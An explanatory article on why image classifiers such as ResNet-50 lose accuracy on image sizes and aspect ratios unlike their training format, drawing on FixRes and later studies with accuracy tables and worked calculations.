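# How image classifiers lose accuracy on unfamiliar image sizes and aspect ratios, and what varied-size training changes

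## What changes when an image changes size or shape

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label, such as "golden retriever" or "school bus", from a fixed list. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and engineers usually train them on pictures in a single square format, often 224 by 224 pixels. Pictures in actual use are larger, smaller or differently proportioned, and a network tends to make more mistakes on them than on pictures in its training format. Much of the research on this problem uses ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Unless stated otherwise, "accuracy" below means top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the highest-scoring label is correct.

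### From photograph to array

A network receives an image as an array of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). *Input size* means the height and width of that array in pixels, which can differ from the size of the original photograph. A 12-megapixel picture and a thumbnail can both become 224×224 arrays.

Preprocessing prepares a photograph for the network. ResNet-50, which has about 25.6 million weights, appears in nearly every study of this subject. Its documentation page in PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, is titled *resnet50* and lists the steps for testing. These are resizing the photograph to 256 pixels, which in practice means its shorter side, cutting out the central 224×224 square, and rescaling the colour values. A newer set of weights for the same network uses a resize to 232 pixels instead. Elsewhere, PyTorch's documentation warns that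 there is no standard recipe across models. Training and test sizes can also differ for a single model. Hugging Face's *Model card for resnet50.ra_in1k* lists 224 pixels for training and 288 for testing.

Training normally uses a different procedure, the *random resized crop*, which cuts out a random region of the photograph and resizes it to the fixed input size. The defaults in PyTorch's *RandomResizedCrop* allow a region covering 8% to 100% of the picture's area, with a width between 0.75 and 1.33 times its height. A crop of 8% magnifies its contents about 3.5 times as much as a crop of the whole picture, so a network with one training input size is still trained on objects of many sizes. In *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019) traced part of the accuracy problem to the mismatch between this procedure and the plain central crop used at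 test time.

### From array to class score

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the array. Each filter produces a map of how strongly its pattern matches at each position, and later layers apply further filters to the maps of earlier ones. Some layers move in steps of two positions instead of one, which halves the height and width of the map. Five halvings divide each side by 32:

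| Input size | Division | Final map | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64×64 | 64 ÷ 32 = 2 | 2×2 | 4 |
| 224×224 | 224 ÷ 32 = 7 | 7×7 | 49 |
| 448×448 | 448 ÷ 32 = 14 | 14×14 | 196 |

ResNet-50 has 2,048 features at each position of that final map. *Global average pooling* averages each feature over all positions, which leaves 2,048 numbers whether the map had 4 positions or 196. The last layer converts them into 1,000 class scores. The averaging lets the network take any input size. AlexNet, an older design, connects the positions of its final map directly to the output layers, so its input size is fixed.

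Hoffer, Weinstein and colleagues (2019) explain in *Mix & Match* that scaling the input scales each feature map by the same factor, apart from small deviations at the edges, and requires no new weights. These deviations affect accuracy. When Touvron and colleagues raised the test size of a ResNet-50 one pixel at a time, accuracy fluctuated and fell at each multiple of 32, where the final map changes size, with a large drop just after 256. They then used only multiples of 32.

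Two more features of a convolutional network matter when image size changes. The *receptive field* of a unit is the region of the input that can influence it. A single 3×3 filter has a receptive field of 3×3 pixels, and two stacked filters have one of 5×5; halving steps make it grow faster. In *Size Matters*, Richter, Byttner and colleagues (2021) treat it as an upper bound on the size of pattern a layer can detect. It depends on the layers, not the input, so a unit with a 100-pixel receptive field can take in the whole of an 80-pixel dog but only part of the same dog at 160 pixels. A *batch normalisation* layer rescales activations (the numbers passing through the network) using a mean and a variance. At test time it uses estimates stored during training, which may not fit a different input size.

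A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches, commonly 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a vector, or token. At that patch size, a 224×224 image gives 14×14 = 196 tokens, a 448×448 image gives 784, and a 64×64 image gives 16. Smaller patches give more tokens. *Native Visual Understanding* (2025) uses the example of a 336×336 image with 14-pixel patches, which gives 576. Attention layers then exchange information among all the tokens, however many there are. The class scores come from either an average over the output tokens or one extra token reserved for the purpose. Attention alone doesn't take the layout of the patches into account, so each token needs a *position embedding*, which encodes where its patch lies in the image.

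### Accepting a size and being accurate at it

PyTorch lists the minimum input for ResNet-50 as 1×1 pixel, which is too small to identify a dog's breed. The listing means only that the network can process an image of that size, and every claim that an architecture "accepts" arbitrary sizes is limited in the same way. Touvron and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 at 224 pixels and measured 77.0% accuracy at that size and 29.4% at 64 pixels, although the calculation ran at both sizes.

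A network that accepts images of different sizes can still lose accuracy when the size changes. Convolution applies the same filters at every position, so a dog that moves to the left produces much the same responses further to the left. Convolution has no similar way of handling changes in scale. Training adjusts the filters to patterns that span certain numbers of pixels, and a dog at a third of its usual size contains different patterns. The last layer's weights are also fitted to averages over 49 positions, and averages over 4 positions have a different spread.

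Accuracy still depends on image size even when a network is retrained at the new size. Richter and colleagues trained ResNet18, a shallower relative of ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 pictures in ten categories. They trained one copy on the original pictures and others on enlarged versions. Accuracy was 84.64% at 32 pixels, 92.79% at 224 and 86.77% at 1,024. Enlarging the pictures adds no information, so the differences reflect how well each size suits the network. They call this a "preferred input size".

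### Four quantities inside the word "resolution"

Papers often use "resolution" to mean input size or any of three other properties. *Apparent object size* is the number of pixels an object spans in the array that the network receives. An object r pixels wide in the photograph has an apparent size of s × r after the photograph is resized by a factor s. *Image detail* is the fine structure present in the image, which enlargement cannot increase. *Field of view* is the part of the scene that the array shows.

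Consider a photograph 1,200 pixels wide and 800 high, with a dog near the centre that spans 250×250 pixels. The standard test recipe shrinks the picture by a factor of 0.32, to 384×256, and cuts out the middle 224×224. The dog now spans 80 pixels, and the array covers the central 700×700 pixels of the original, about half its area. Starting from that array, simple operations can alter the four quantities more or less separately:

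| Operation | Input size | Dog spans | Detail | Region shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 224×224 | 80 pixels | that of a 224-pixel image | 700×700 |
| Paste onto a blank 448×448 canvas | 448×448 | 80 pixels | that of a 224-pixel image | 700×700 |
| Shrink to 112, enlarge back to 224 | 224×224 | 80 pixels | that of a 112-pixel image | 700×700 |
| Shrink to 112, paste onto a blank 224×224 canvas | 224×224 | 40 pixels | that of a 112-pixel image | 700×700 |
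| Blank out all but the middle 112×112 | 224×224 | 80 pixels | that of a 224-pixel image | 350×350 |

Pasting the picture onto the large canvas changes only the input size, while shrinking and re-enlarging it removes only detail. In the two rows where the picture is shrunk to 112 pixels, the detail, input size and region are the same, and only the size of the dog differs. Blanking out the margin narrows the field of view without changing the dog.

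Ordinary resizing changes several things at once. Preparing the same photograph at 448 pixels instead of 224 (resize to 512, crop 448) doubles the input size, apparent object size and detail, while the field of view stays the same. If the photograph were only 200 pixels high, the input and the objects in it would grow just as much, but with almost no gain in detail. A finding that accuracy rises with resolution therefore doesn't show which of these changes caused the improvement.

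Several experiments have separated the effects of lost detail, input size and object size. Richter and colleagues trained separate networks on ImageNet pictures at 224 pixels, on the same pictures shrunk to 32, and on the shrunken pictures enlarged back to 224. VGG16, an older convolutional network, reached 15% of its 224-pixel accuracy on the small pictures and 66% on the re-enlarged ones, while ResNet-50 reached 28% and 72%. Lost detail therefore explains only part of the drop. Because enlarging a picture also enlarges the objects in it, the researchers separated the two effects by placing 32-pixel CIFAR-10 pictures at random positions on a black 160-pixel canvas. Layer by layer, the network behaved much as it had on the 32-pixel pictures alone, and very differently from a network trained on pictures enlarged to 160. This suggests that the effect comes from object size, with input size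 acting as a proxy for it.

Nishikawa (2026), in *What Input Resolution Is Required for Bird Species Identification*, held detail equal in another way, by first reducing every bird photograph to N×N pixels. One pipeline then enlarged the result to 224 for a network trained at 224, and the other fed the N×N array to a network retrained at that size. At N = 16, ResNet-50 scored 23.9% in the first pipeline and 71.7% in the second. Richter and colleagues found that enlarging helped on ImageNet, but they retrained for the enlarged pictures and Nishikawa did not. Nishikawa describes the difference as a comparison of two whole pipelines, since weights, training size and input geometry all change at once.

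When a model's input size is fixed, showing more of an image means showing it in less detail. *Effects of model architecture and learning strategies on deep learning-based recognition* (2026), a study of microscope images of sewage sludge, tested 48 models with two cropping methods. One shrank the central 1,216×1,216 pixels to the model's input size, and the other cut a piece of the input size directly from the centre. For a 224-pixel model, the direct cut would keep the original resolution but show only about 3% of the larger crop's area. *SPARC* (2026) found the same trade-off in vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. Widening the crop around the relevant object helped at first because it added context. With crops limited to 256 pixels, performance peaked at around 2.5 times the size of the tight crop and collapsed beyond 4 times, as the object lost too much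 detail.

The fraction of the image that an object fills also varies, and this can affect how a model represents the object even when the object's own pixels stay the same. In *Beyond Resolution*, Meivar, Kedem and colleagues (2026) pasted identical 256-pixel object crops onto grey canvases from 256 to 1,536 pixels wide, so that the crops filled the smallest canvas but only 1/36 of the largest. They compared the feature vectors that DINOv3-L, a large vision transformer, produced for the same object on different canvases. Between the smallest and largest canvases, the similarity was 0.77, where 1 would mean the vectors pointed in the same direction. They studied image matching rather than classification, so the figure does not measure lost accuracy, but it does show that a blank margin can change the features. In *VariViT*, Varma, Shit and colleagues (2026) note that the proportion of foreground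 to background also varies widely in medical images cropped to a fixed size.

### Changes of shape

*Aspect ratio* is width divided by height. The dog photograph has an aspect ratio of 1.5. Resizing it to 384×256 without cropping keeps that ratio, so the array is not square but its contents are undistorted. The dog spans 80×80 pixels, and a network that downsamples by 32 produces a final map 12 positions wide and 8 high. Resizing the photograph to 256×256 instead gives an ordinary square array and an 8×8 final map, but the dog is now 53 pixels wide and 80 high. Resizing width and height by different factors, which distorts the shapes of objects, is called *stretching*.

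The non-square array tests a network on a changed layout of positions with every local pattern intact, while the stretched square tests it on altered patterns. Random resized crops already include some stretching, since by default they can turn a region with an aspect ratio of up to 1.33 into a square, but squeezing a photograph with an aspect ratio of 1.5 into a square exceeds that range.

*Padding to fit*, also called letterboxing, avoids both the distortion and the unusual shape, but it makes the object smaller. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) describes the usual form, which resizes the picture along its longer side, centres it and fills the rest of the square with black. The dog then spans 53×53 pixels, with blank bands above and below the picture. *SigLIP 2* (2025) compromises by choosing a height and width that are whole multiples of the patch size and close to the picture's proportions.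 With 16-pixel patches and a width of 384 pixels, the distortion in width is at most 15/384, or about 4%.

### Ranges and measures of loss

*Single-size training* uses one fixed input size. *Varied-size training* draws the input size from a set or a range. A test size is *in range* if it lies within the span of the training sizes and *out of range* otherwise. Hoffer and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR pictures at 16, 24, 32 and 40 pixels. A test at 28 pixels would be in range, although no training picture had that size, and a test at 48 would be out of range. After single-size training, every other size is out of range. When an experiment varies the size of the object instead, the range refers to object sizes. A 224-pixel image with an unusually small dog in it can therefore be in range for image size but out of range for object size.

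Standard benchmarks for vision-language models test each image at one fixed resolution, as *Can't Find Waldo* (2026) points out, so many evaluations don't measure how much accuracy is lost when the size changes. When researchers do test several sizes, they can report the loss in two ways. The loss in percentage points is the accuracy at the reference size minus the accuracy at the changed size. *Retention* is the accuracy at the changed size divided by the accuracy at the reference size. The two measures can rank models differently. Suppose model A falls from 80% to 60% and model B from 50% to 35%. A loses more points than B (20 versus 15) but retains more of its accuracy (75% versus 70%), because the same proportional loss is more points for a model that starts with higher accuracy.

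Such reversals occur in published data. In one experiment by Touvron and colleagues, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained at 384 pixels fell from 76.7% at its own size to 57.0% at 160, and that of one trained at 64 pixels fell from 60.0% to 42.4%. The 384-pixel network lost more points (19.7 against 17.6) but retained a larger share of its accuracy (74% against 71%). *VisualDeltas* (2026) reports a similar result for two vision-language models answering questions about pictures reduced from 40% to 10% of their original resolution. The larger model dropped from 66.60% to 33.40% and the smaller from 55.81% to 25.19%. Again, the more accurate model lost more points (about 33 against 31) but retained a larger share of its accuracy (about 50% against 45%).

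Both measures depend on the choice of reference. The ResNet-50 trained at 64 pixels was most accurate at 96 pixels, with 61.6%, and its retention at 160 pixels drops to 69% when measured against that peak. Retention also has a floor above zero, because guessing gets some images right. Nishikawa's task had six species, so guessing would get about 17% right. ResNet-50 scored 23.9% on the most degraded birds, which is 26% of the 92.1% it scored at full size, but guessing would retain 18%. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so guessing hardly affects retention there.

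A fixed tolerance in percentage points has a similar problem, because it is stricter for more accurate models. Nishikawa defines the minimum required size as the smallest N at which a model's accuracy stays within five points of its accuracy at 224 pixels. A model with 92% accuracy at 224 must keep about 95% of that accuracy, while a model with 50% must keep only 90%. In the pipeline that enlarges every picture back to 224 pixels, the minimum is 112 to 128 pixels for convolutional networks. N measures image detail in that pipeline, because the input size is always 224.

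## Why a network trained at one input size does worse at another

A ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels classifies 29.4% of ImageNet pictures correctly at 64 pixels, while one trained at 64 pixels classifies 63.2% of the same 64-pixel images correctly. The two networks have the same layers, receive the same image detail and end in the same 2×2 map, so none of these can explain the 33.8-point gap. Touvron and colleagues, who measured both figures, traced the loss to two changes. Objects appear at sizes that were rare or absent in training, and the last layer receives averages unlike the ones it was fitted to. The repairs they tried are some of the best evidence on how much each change matters.

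The pattern extends beyond ImageNet classifiers. *The Impact of Image Resolution on Biomedical Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models that answer questions about medical images did worse when training and test resolutions differed than when both were low.

### How large an object appears in training and in testing

The same object, such as a dog, tends to span more pixels in training than in testing, even when the input size is 224 pixels in both, because random resized crop often enlarges a small part of the photograph.

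Suppose a photograph is H pixels high and W pixels wide. For each training crop, the software draws a number σ² between 0.08 and 1, with every value equally likely, and cuts out a region covering that share of the photograph's area. It also draws α, the ratio between the region's two sides. The sides are

σ√(αHW) and σ√(HW/α),

and their product is σ²HW, the intended area. The 2019 paper prints √σ where these formulas have σ. That contradicts its own sampling rule and its equation for the scale factor, both of which need an area of σ²HW. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) also puts the sampled quantity under the root, but there the symbol stands for the area share itself, so the formula is correct. The slip probably comes from mixing the two conventions.

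Now take a square region from a square photograph. Its side is σ√(HW), and resizing it to the training input size, K_train, scales its contents by K_train / (σ√(HW)). The test recipe resizes the whole photograph to K_image, normally 256 pixels, which scales its contents by K_image / √(HW). Cutting out the central 224 pixels afterwards doesn't change the scale. Dividing the test scale by the training scale gives

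object size in testing / object size in training = σ × K_image / K_train.

The photograph's own pixel count cancels out. Touvron and colleagues make the same point with a simple camera model. For cameras with an ordinary field of view, an object of width R at distance Z spans roughly K_image × R/Z pixels at test time. A dog one metre long and three metres away spans about 85 pixels, whether the camera recorded one megapixel or twelve. In training it spans about 75/σ pixels, or between 75 and 267.

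Since σ runs from 0.28 (the square root of 0.08) to 1, and 256/224 is 1.14, the ratio runs from 0.32 to 1.14. At the low end, the object is a third as large in testing as in the training crop. The average needs one more step. Drawing σ² evenly makes large values of σ more common than small ones, with a density proportional to σ, so the mean of σ is

(2/3) × (1³ − 0.28³) / (1² − 0.28²) = (2/3) × 0.978 / 0.922 ≈ 0.71.

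Multiplying by 1.14 gives an expected ratio of about 0.81, which the paper rounds to 0.80. But in about a quarter of training crops, those with σ above 0.875, the object appears smaller than it will in testing.

Few photographs are square, so the 0.81 figure is best read as an estimate for a typical photograph. In the 1,200×800 dog photograph, the dog spans 80 pixels after the standard test recipe. A square training crop with σ = 0.5 covers a quarter of the picture and shows the dog at 114 pixels. The ratio of test size to training size is 0.70, higher than the 0.57 the formula gives, because the test recipe resizes by the shorter side. But a square crop can't cover more than two thirds of a photograph of this shape, which rules out the largest values of σ and lowers the average again.

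### Does the size mismatch cost accuracy?

If the mismatch in object size between training and testing lowers accuracy, slightly larger test images should help. Enlarging only the resize step would match the object sizes but crop away more of the picture, so Touvron and colleagues enlarged the resize and the crop together. The average ratio of test to training object size is 0.81, which gives a test size of 224/0.81, or about 277 pixels. Matching the average object size instead of the average ratio gives about 306, because 1/σ averages 1.56. The network trained at 224 pixels scored 77.0% at 224, 78.4% at 288, 78.3% at 320 and 76.6% at 448. The best of these sizes, 288, is close to both estimates.

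Training at a smaller input size can also match the sizes. With a test size of 224, the expected ratio is 1.13 for a network trained at 160 pixels and 0.81 for one trained at 224, so training at 160 gives the closer match. The network trained at 160 scored 77.3%, and the one trained at 224 scored 77.0%. Accuracy was lower when the ratio was further from 1, at 75.7% for training at 128 (a ratio of 1.42) and 70.5% for training at 384 (0.47).

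The 0.3-point advantage is weak evidence by itself. The paper reports a standard deviation of about 0.03 points, but this comes from repeatedly scoring overlapping 90% subsets of the validation set and leaves out variation between training runs. With 50,000 validation images, the sampling error on one accuracy figure near 77% is about 0.19 points. The 1.4-point gain from testing at 288 is much more reliable.

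Touvron and colleagues tested this more directly by retraining their networks without random resized crop, using a plain resize followed by a random crop of fixed size instead. The best test size for the 224-pixel network fell from 288 to 256, and the gain over testing at 224 shrank from 1.4 points to 0.6. They concluded that random resized crop is the main reason larger test arrays help. The object-size calculation doesn't account for the remaining gain, which may come from the extra image detail in larger arrays.

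Removing random resized crop also made networks less accurate at much larger test sizes. Networks trained at 128 pixels scored 69.6% at a test size of 384 with the crop and only 44.8% without it. At 64 pixels, the crop made no real difference (48.3% with it and 48.7% without). This fits how the crop works, since it can only magnify objects relative to the whole picture. Although the crop creates the mismatch, it also trains the network on large objects, which reduces the loss of accuracy when test images are larger.

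Later work agrees with this finding, although most of it does not isolate the cause. *Input Resolution Downsizing as a Compression Technique for Vision Deep Learning Systems* (2025) trained ResNet-50 networks at 64 to 176 pixels with a modern PyTorch recipe. Accuracy still peaked above the training size, and the paper gives the same explanation. *DeiT III* (2022) replaced random resized crop with a simpler crop when training vision transformers on a larger version of ImageNet, and accuracy rose significantly. The simpler crop reduces the mismatch in object size and shape, but it is also more likely to contain the labelled object. If a crop of a zebra photo misses the zebra, it is still labelled "zebra", so more accurate labels could explain much of the gain.

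*DailyMAE* (2024) compared two ways of raising the input size from 160 to 224 pixels while fine-tuning a vision transformer (training an already trained network further). One kept the visible share of the picture constant, so objects grew; the other kept objects the same size, so more of the picture became visible. The first reached 83.27% accuracy and the second 83.13%, compared with 83.21% for training at a fixed 224 pixels. Both schedules ended with the same crop settings at 224 pixels, so the small difference relates to how the size was raised during training and is little evidence about the effect of changing size at test time.

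### Averages over fewer positions

Object size is only part of the change. At 64 pixels, a ResNet-50 averages each final feature over 4 positions instead of 49. Before the averaging, a step called ReLU replaces every negative value with zero, so an average can be zero only if the feature is absent at every position. That seldom happens with 49 positions and often with 4. Touvron and colleagues measured the averages on ImageNet's validation pictures:

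| Test size | Positions averaged | Averages equal to zero | Averages above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 49 | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| 64 | 4 | 29.8% | 11.9% |

Both extremes become more common because an average over fewer values varies more. If the positions were independent, cutting them from 49 to 4 would multiply the spread by √(49/4), or 3.5. Neighbouring positions respond to overlapping parts of the picture, so the real increase should be smaller. At 448 pixels, with 196 positions, the averages included fewer zeros and varied less.

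The last layer's weights are fitted to averages over 49 positions. Increasing the test size at first brings objects closer to their training size but moves the averages away from what they were in training, so the two effects work against each other. Reducing the test size makes both mismatches worse. At 64 pixels, the average object is only 0.23 times its training size, by the same formula as before. Together, the two effects are consistent with this network's uneven losses, which are 0.4 points when the test size doubles to 448 and 47.6 points when it falls to 64.

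### Borders and rounding

Accuracy jitters as the input size changes one pixel at a time, with drops at multiples of 32, because the network's filters move across the image in fixed steps. Some sizes don't divide evenly into those steps, so the filters process the edges of the image unevenly.

In ResNet-50, increasing the width and height of an image by one pixel can add a row and a column to the final feature map. Each of the network's five halvings rounds up, so a width of 256 pixels shrinks to 128, 64, 32, 16 and then 8 positions, while a width of 257 shrinks to 129, 65, 33, 17 and then 9. The added row and column are centred on the edge of the picture, where much of the surrounding area is blank padding. They contain 17 of the map's 81 positions, and because global average pooling weights all positions equally, they make up 21% of the average. This helps explain the large drop in accuracy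 just after 256 pixels. Accuracy still rose overall in that range, so border effects add noise to the curve but don't determine its shape. An experiment that compares, for example, 250 with 260 pixels could easily confuse a border effect with the overall trend.

### What the repairs reveal

Putting the skewed averages back in their training range did not improve accuracy, which suggests that the skew is not the main problem. Touvron and colleagues fitted the averages at each test size with a Fréchet distribution, a standard curve for quantities dominated by their largest values. They then shifted and rescaled the non-zero averages so that the curve matched the one from training. The fit was almost perfect, but accuracy stayed at 29.4% at 64 pixels and 78.4% at 288, and went from 76.6% to 76.5% at 448. The main text of the paper calls the improvement "measurable but limited", but the figures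 in its appendix show none.

The Fréchet correction treats all 2,048 features alike and leaves the zeros unchanged. A second correction adjusted each feature separately before the ReLU step, so it could change the number of zeros. It raised accuracy by 0.4 points at 64 pixels but lowered it by 0.9 at 384. Fine-tuning worked much better. In the table below, each repair starts from the same ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels, and the last row gives networks trained at the test size for comparison.

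| Network | Accuracy at 64 | Accuracy at 384 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at 224, unchanged | 29.4% | 77.7% |
| Each feature's distribution matched | 29.8% | 76.8% |
| Classifier retuned | 40.6% | 78.9% |
| Classifier and last batch normalisation retuned | 41.7% | 79.0% |
| Trained at the test size | 63.2% | 78.2% |

Retuning only the classifier, meaning the last layer, brings 11.2 of the 12.3 points gained at 64 pixels. The classifier evidently needs different weights for the features it receives at the new size, and restoring the features' old range does not have the same effect. Fine-tuning also allowed a switch from training crops to the test recipe, which removes the object-size mismatch in the retuned layers. That switch contributed little, since the network still reached 40.4% at 64 pixels and 78.9% at 384 when fine-tuned with training crops.

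At 64 pixels, retuning closes 12.3 of the 33.8 points between the unchanged network and the one trained at 64, or about 36%. The share is similar in two other cases. It is 29% for the 224-pixel network tested at 128, and 36% for a network trained at 128 and tested at 64. The 47.6 points lost between 224 and 64 pixels can then be divided roughly as follows:

- 13.8 points remain lost even after training at 64 pixels, and reflect the difficulty of the smaller pictures for this architecture.
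- 12.3 points come back when the last layers are retuned.
- 21.5 points come back only when the whole network is trained at 64 pixels.

The last item suggests that the problem lies in the earlier layers. Their filters learned patterns at one range of object sizes, and at 64 pixels even a retuned classifier can't recover the class from the features they produce. We can't tell from this experiment where in those layers the problem arises, because everything before the last batch normalisation stayed frozen. One possible reason is receptive fields, which the section on depth covers.

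Filters that fit badly when frozen may still be a good starting point for more training. *An Analysis of Scale Invariance in Object Detection* (2017) shrank pictures, enlarged them back to 224 pixels and used them to fine-tune a network trained on full-detail 224-pixel pictures. The fine-tuned network was more accurate than one designed for small pictures. Enlarging the pictures brings objects back towards the size that the filters were trained on, and the 64-pixel tests did not include this step.

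At the larger test size of 384 pixels, however, the retuned network is more accurate than the one trained at 384, by 79.0% to 78.2%, so there is no sign that its earlier layers limit its accuracy. It also took less training time. Training at 224 and retuning at 384 took the equivalent of 151.5 hours on a single graphics processor, compared with 348.5 hours for training at 384 from the start. This is the practical appeal of the method, which became known as *FixRes*.

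Larger networks also benefit from retuning. PNASNet-5-Large, trained at 331 pixels, scored 82.8% at 480 pixels without retuning, 83.4% with its last two layers retuned, and 83.7% with its last three blocks retuned as well. A very large ResNeXt-101 rose from 85.4% at 224 pixels to 86.4% at 320 after retuning, the highest single-crop ImageNet result known to the researchers at the time. In 2020, Touvron and colleagues extended the method to EfficientNet, another family of convolutional networks, and again improved on the best published results.

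### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation is an obvious possible cause, because its stored means and variances may not fit the new size. Researchers can test this easily by running a few hundred batches of training pictures through the network at the new size and recording the new means and variances, without changing any weights.

Hoffer and colleagues recalibrated the batch normalisation statistics and found "little or no effect" on networks trained at a single size. On ImageNet, recalibration made such networks worse, so they reported their results without it. This suggests that stale statistics are not the main cause of the accuracy loss, since fresh ones should then have recovered much of it. The FixRes results support this. Once the classifier had been retuned, also retuning the last batch normalisation layer gained only 1.1 points at 64 pixels and 0.1 at 384. Recalibration does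 help after varied-size training, as a later section describes.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Scale Calibrated Training*, found a much larger effect, but in networks trained on two sizes at once. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 pictures at 32 pixels alone, or at 32 and 16 pixels together, and averaged three runs of each:

| Network and normalisation | Trained at 32 | Trained at 32 and 16 |
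|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, shared batch normalisation | 92.58% | 90.83% |
| ResNet-110, shared batch normalisation | 93.59% | 86.25% |
| ResNet-110, no normalisation | 92.27% | 93.38% |
| ResNet-110, separate batch normalisation per size | – | 94.46% |

With shared batch normalisation, adding the small pictures lowered accuracy by 1.75 points in the 32-layer network (ResNet-32) and by 7.34 points in the 110-layer network (ResNet-110). The small pictures improved accuracy when the networks were trained without normalisation, using Fixup, a method that relies on carefully chosen starting weights instead. ResNet-110 was most accurate, at 94.46%, when it was trained on both sizes with separate batch normalisation for each. Yu and colleagues also plotted the activations of ResNet-32 for the two sizes. With shared batch normalisation, the distributions were nearly identical in the early layers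 and far apart by the last stage. With Fixup, they stayed close throughout.

This is good evidence that one set of statistics can't work for two very different sizes, and that the error builds up with depth. It doesn't show how much accuracy a single-size network loses for the same reason. Measuring that would require training a network at one size without batch normalisation and evaluating it at another, which their ImageNet tests at reduced sizes don't do. The recalibration result of Hoffer and colleagues is more relevant to single-size networks, and it suggests that batch normalisation is a minor cause of the loss.

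### Input size without extra detail

Most of these experiments change input size, object size and detail together. The 2017 study partly avoided this by enlarging its shrunken pictures back to 224 pixels before they reached the network. The final map therefore kept its 49 positions, and the borders fell where they had in training. Accuracy still suffered before fine-tuning, so an unfamiliar level of detail can reduce accuracy even when the number of positions stays the same.

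*Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (Leutenegger, 2026) tried the reverse, raising input size while holding detail down. Leutenegger trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 at 32 pixels and then showed them 720 photographs at sizes from 32 to 224 pixels. In one version, the photographs kept the detail available at each size. In the other, they were first shrunk to 32 pixels and then enlarged. The experiment measured the similarity between the networks' first block and brain scans of three people, rather than accuracy. The scans were taken from the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process visual input.

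With detail held at 32 pixels, the trained networks' similarity score fell from 0.046 to about 0.015 when the input grew to 64 pixels, and it stayed there up to 224. With full detail, it declined gradually to 0.023 at 224. Scores for untrained networks of the same design stayed between 0.045 and 0.053 in both versions. Leutenegger concluded that the decline depends on input size and that extra detail reduces it.

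That would support the idea that trained filters depend on the scale of their training pictures, but the similarity score is a poor guide to classification. A ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels also matched V1 best at low resolution, where its accuracy collapses. The result also depends on how the comparison is made. In a November 2026 follow-up, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, Leutenegger put all the network's features on a common scale before comparing them. This cut the untrained networks' lead at 224 pixels with limited detail from 0.035 to 0.002. With full detail, their lead grew by 0.002 between 32 and 224 pixels, down from 0.031. When Leutenegger instead used the features to predict the brain responses directly, the trained networks were ahead by the same margin at both sizes.

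## Measurements of accuracy across training and test sizes

A train-by-test grid shows how accuracy depends on both training size and test size. Researchers train one copy of a network at each of several input sizes, keep everything else the same, and test every copy at every size. Each column of the table shows one copy's accuracy at each test size, and each row compares the copies on the same images at a single test size.

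### The ResNet-50 grid

Touvron and colleagues built such a grid in 2019 with ResNet-50 and ImageNet. Every network had the same 120-epoch training schedule and the standard random resized crop. Part of the grid follows, with each network's best result in bold:

| Test size | Trained at 64 | Trained at 128 | Trained at 224 | Trained at 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 63.2% | 48.3% | 29.4% | 12.6% |
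| 128 | **68.2%** | 73.3% | 65.4% | 48.0% |
| 224 | 55.3% | **75.7%** | 77.0% | 70.5% |
| 288 | 42.4% | 73.8% | **78.4%** | 75.2% |
| 384 | 23.8% | 69.6% | 77.7% | 78.2% |
| 448 | 13.0% | 65.8% | 76.6% | **78.8%** |

All four networks did best at a test size above their training size, mainly because random resized crop tends to magnify objects in training. The network trained at 224 pixels was most accurate at 288, but its accuracy at 256 was only 0.4 points lower, so the exact position of the peak means little.

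The network trained at 224 pixels is within 2.2 points of the best network in the grid at every test size from 224 to 448. It trails the best network by 7.9 points at 128 pixels and by far more at 64.

### Larger images, smaller images and the training crop

Accuracy falls much less when test images are three times the training size than when they are a third of it. The network trained at 128 pixels loses 3.7 points when tested at 384, while the network trained at 384 loses 30.2 points when tested at 128. This difference nearly disappears in a second grid, for which Touvron and colleagues trained without random resized crop.

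| Training size → test size | With random resized crop | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 64 → 128 (×2) | 63.2% → 68.2% (+5.0) | 60.0% → 54.2% (−5.8) |
| 128 → 384 (×3) | 73.3% → 69.6% (−3.7) | 70.8% → 44.8% (−26.0) |
| 64 → 384 (×6) | 63.2% → 23.8% (−39.4) | 60.0% → 4.3% (−55.7) |
| 128 → 64 (÷2) | 73.3% → 48.3% (−25.0) | 70.8% → 48.7% (−22.1) |
| 384 → 128 (÷3) | 78.2% → 48.0% (−30.2) | 76.7% → 46.0% (−30.7) |
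| 384 → 64 (÷6) | 78.2% → 12.6% (−65.6) | 76.7% → 11.5% (−65.2) |

The crop reduces the accuracy loss by 11 to 22 points when test images are larger than training images, and changes it by less than 3 points when they are smaller.

A plausible explanation is that the crop can magnify objects in training but can't shrink them. At a test size of 384, the standard recipe first resizes a square photograph to 439 pixels on each side. A 128-pixel training crop shows objects at the same scale when its side is 128/439 = 0.29 of the photograph's side. The smallest crop has a side of 0.28, so the 128-pixel network was trained on some objects at this scale, though only in about one crop in 200. The 64-pixel network would need a crop with a side of 0.15, which never occurs, and its accuracy at 384 pixels collapses. The 384-pixel network tested at 128 would need a training crop 2.6 times as wide as the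 photograph.

This is an inference from the two grids, and the paper doesn't test it. Removing the crop also removes some mild stretching and many close-up views of parts of objects, either of which could help a network classify enlarged images.

The losses in the table also partly reflect image detail, because a 128-pixel image contains less than a 384-pixel one and should be harder for any network to classify. Comparing networks on the same test images avoids this problem. With the crop, the 128-pixel network is 8.6 points behind the 384-pixel network on 384-pixel images, and the 384-pixel network is 25.3 points behind on 128-pixel images. Without the crop, the gaps are 31.9 and 24.8 points, so enlargement reduces accuracy more than reduction does, as it also does for the twofold and sixfold changes. The crop seems to be largely responsible for the familiar pattern of classifiers coping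 better with larger images than with smaller ones.

Retuning the last layers doesn't remove the asymmetry between larger and smaller test sizes in networks trained with the crop. It raises the accuracy of the network trained at 128 pixels to 74.8% at 384 pixels, higher than its accuracy at 128 pixels. The network trained at 384 pixels reaches only 55.7% at 128.

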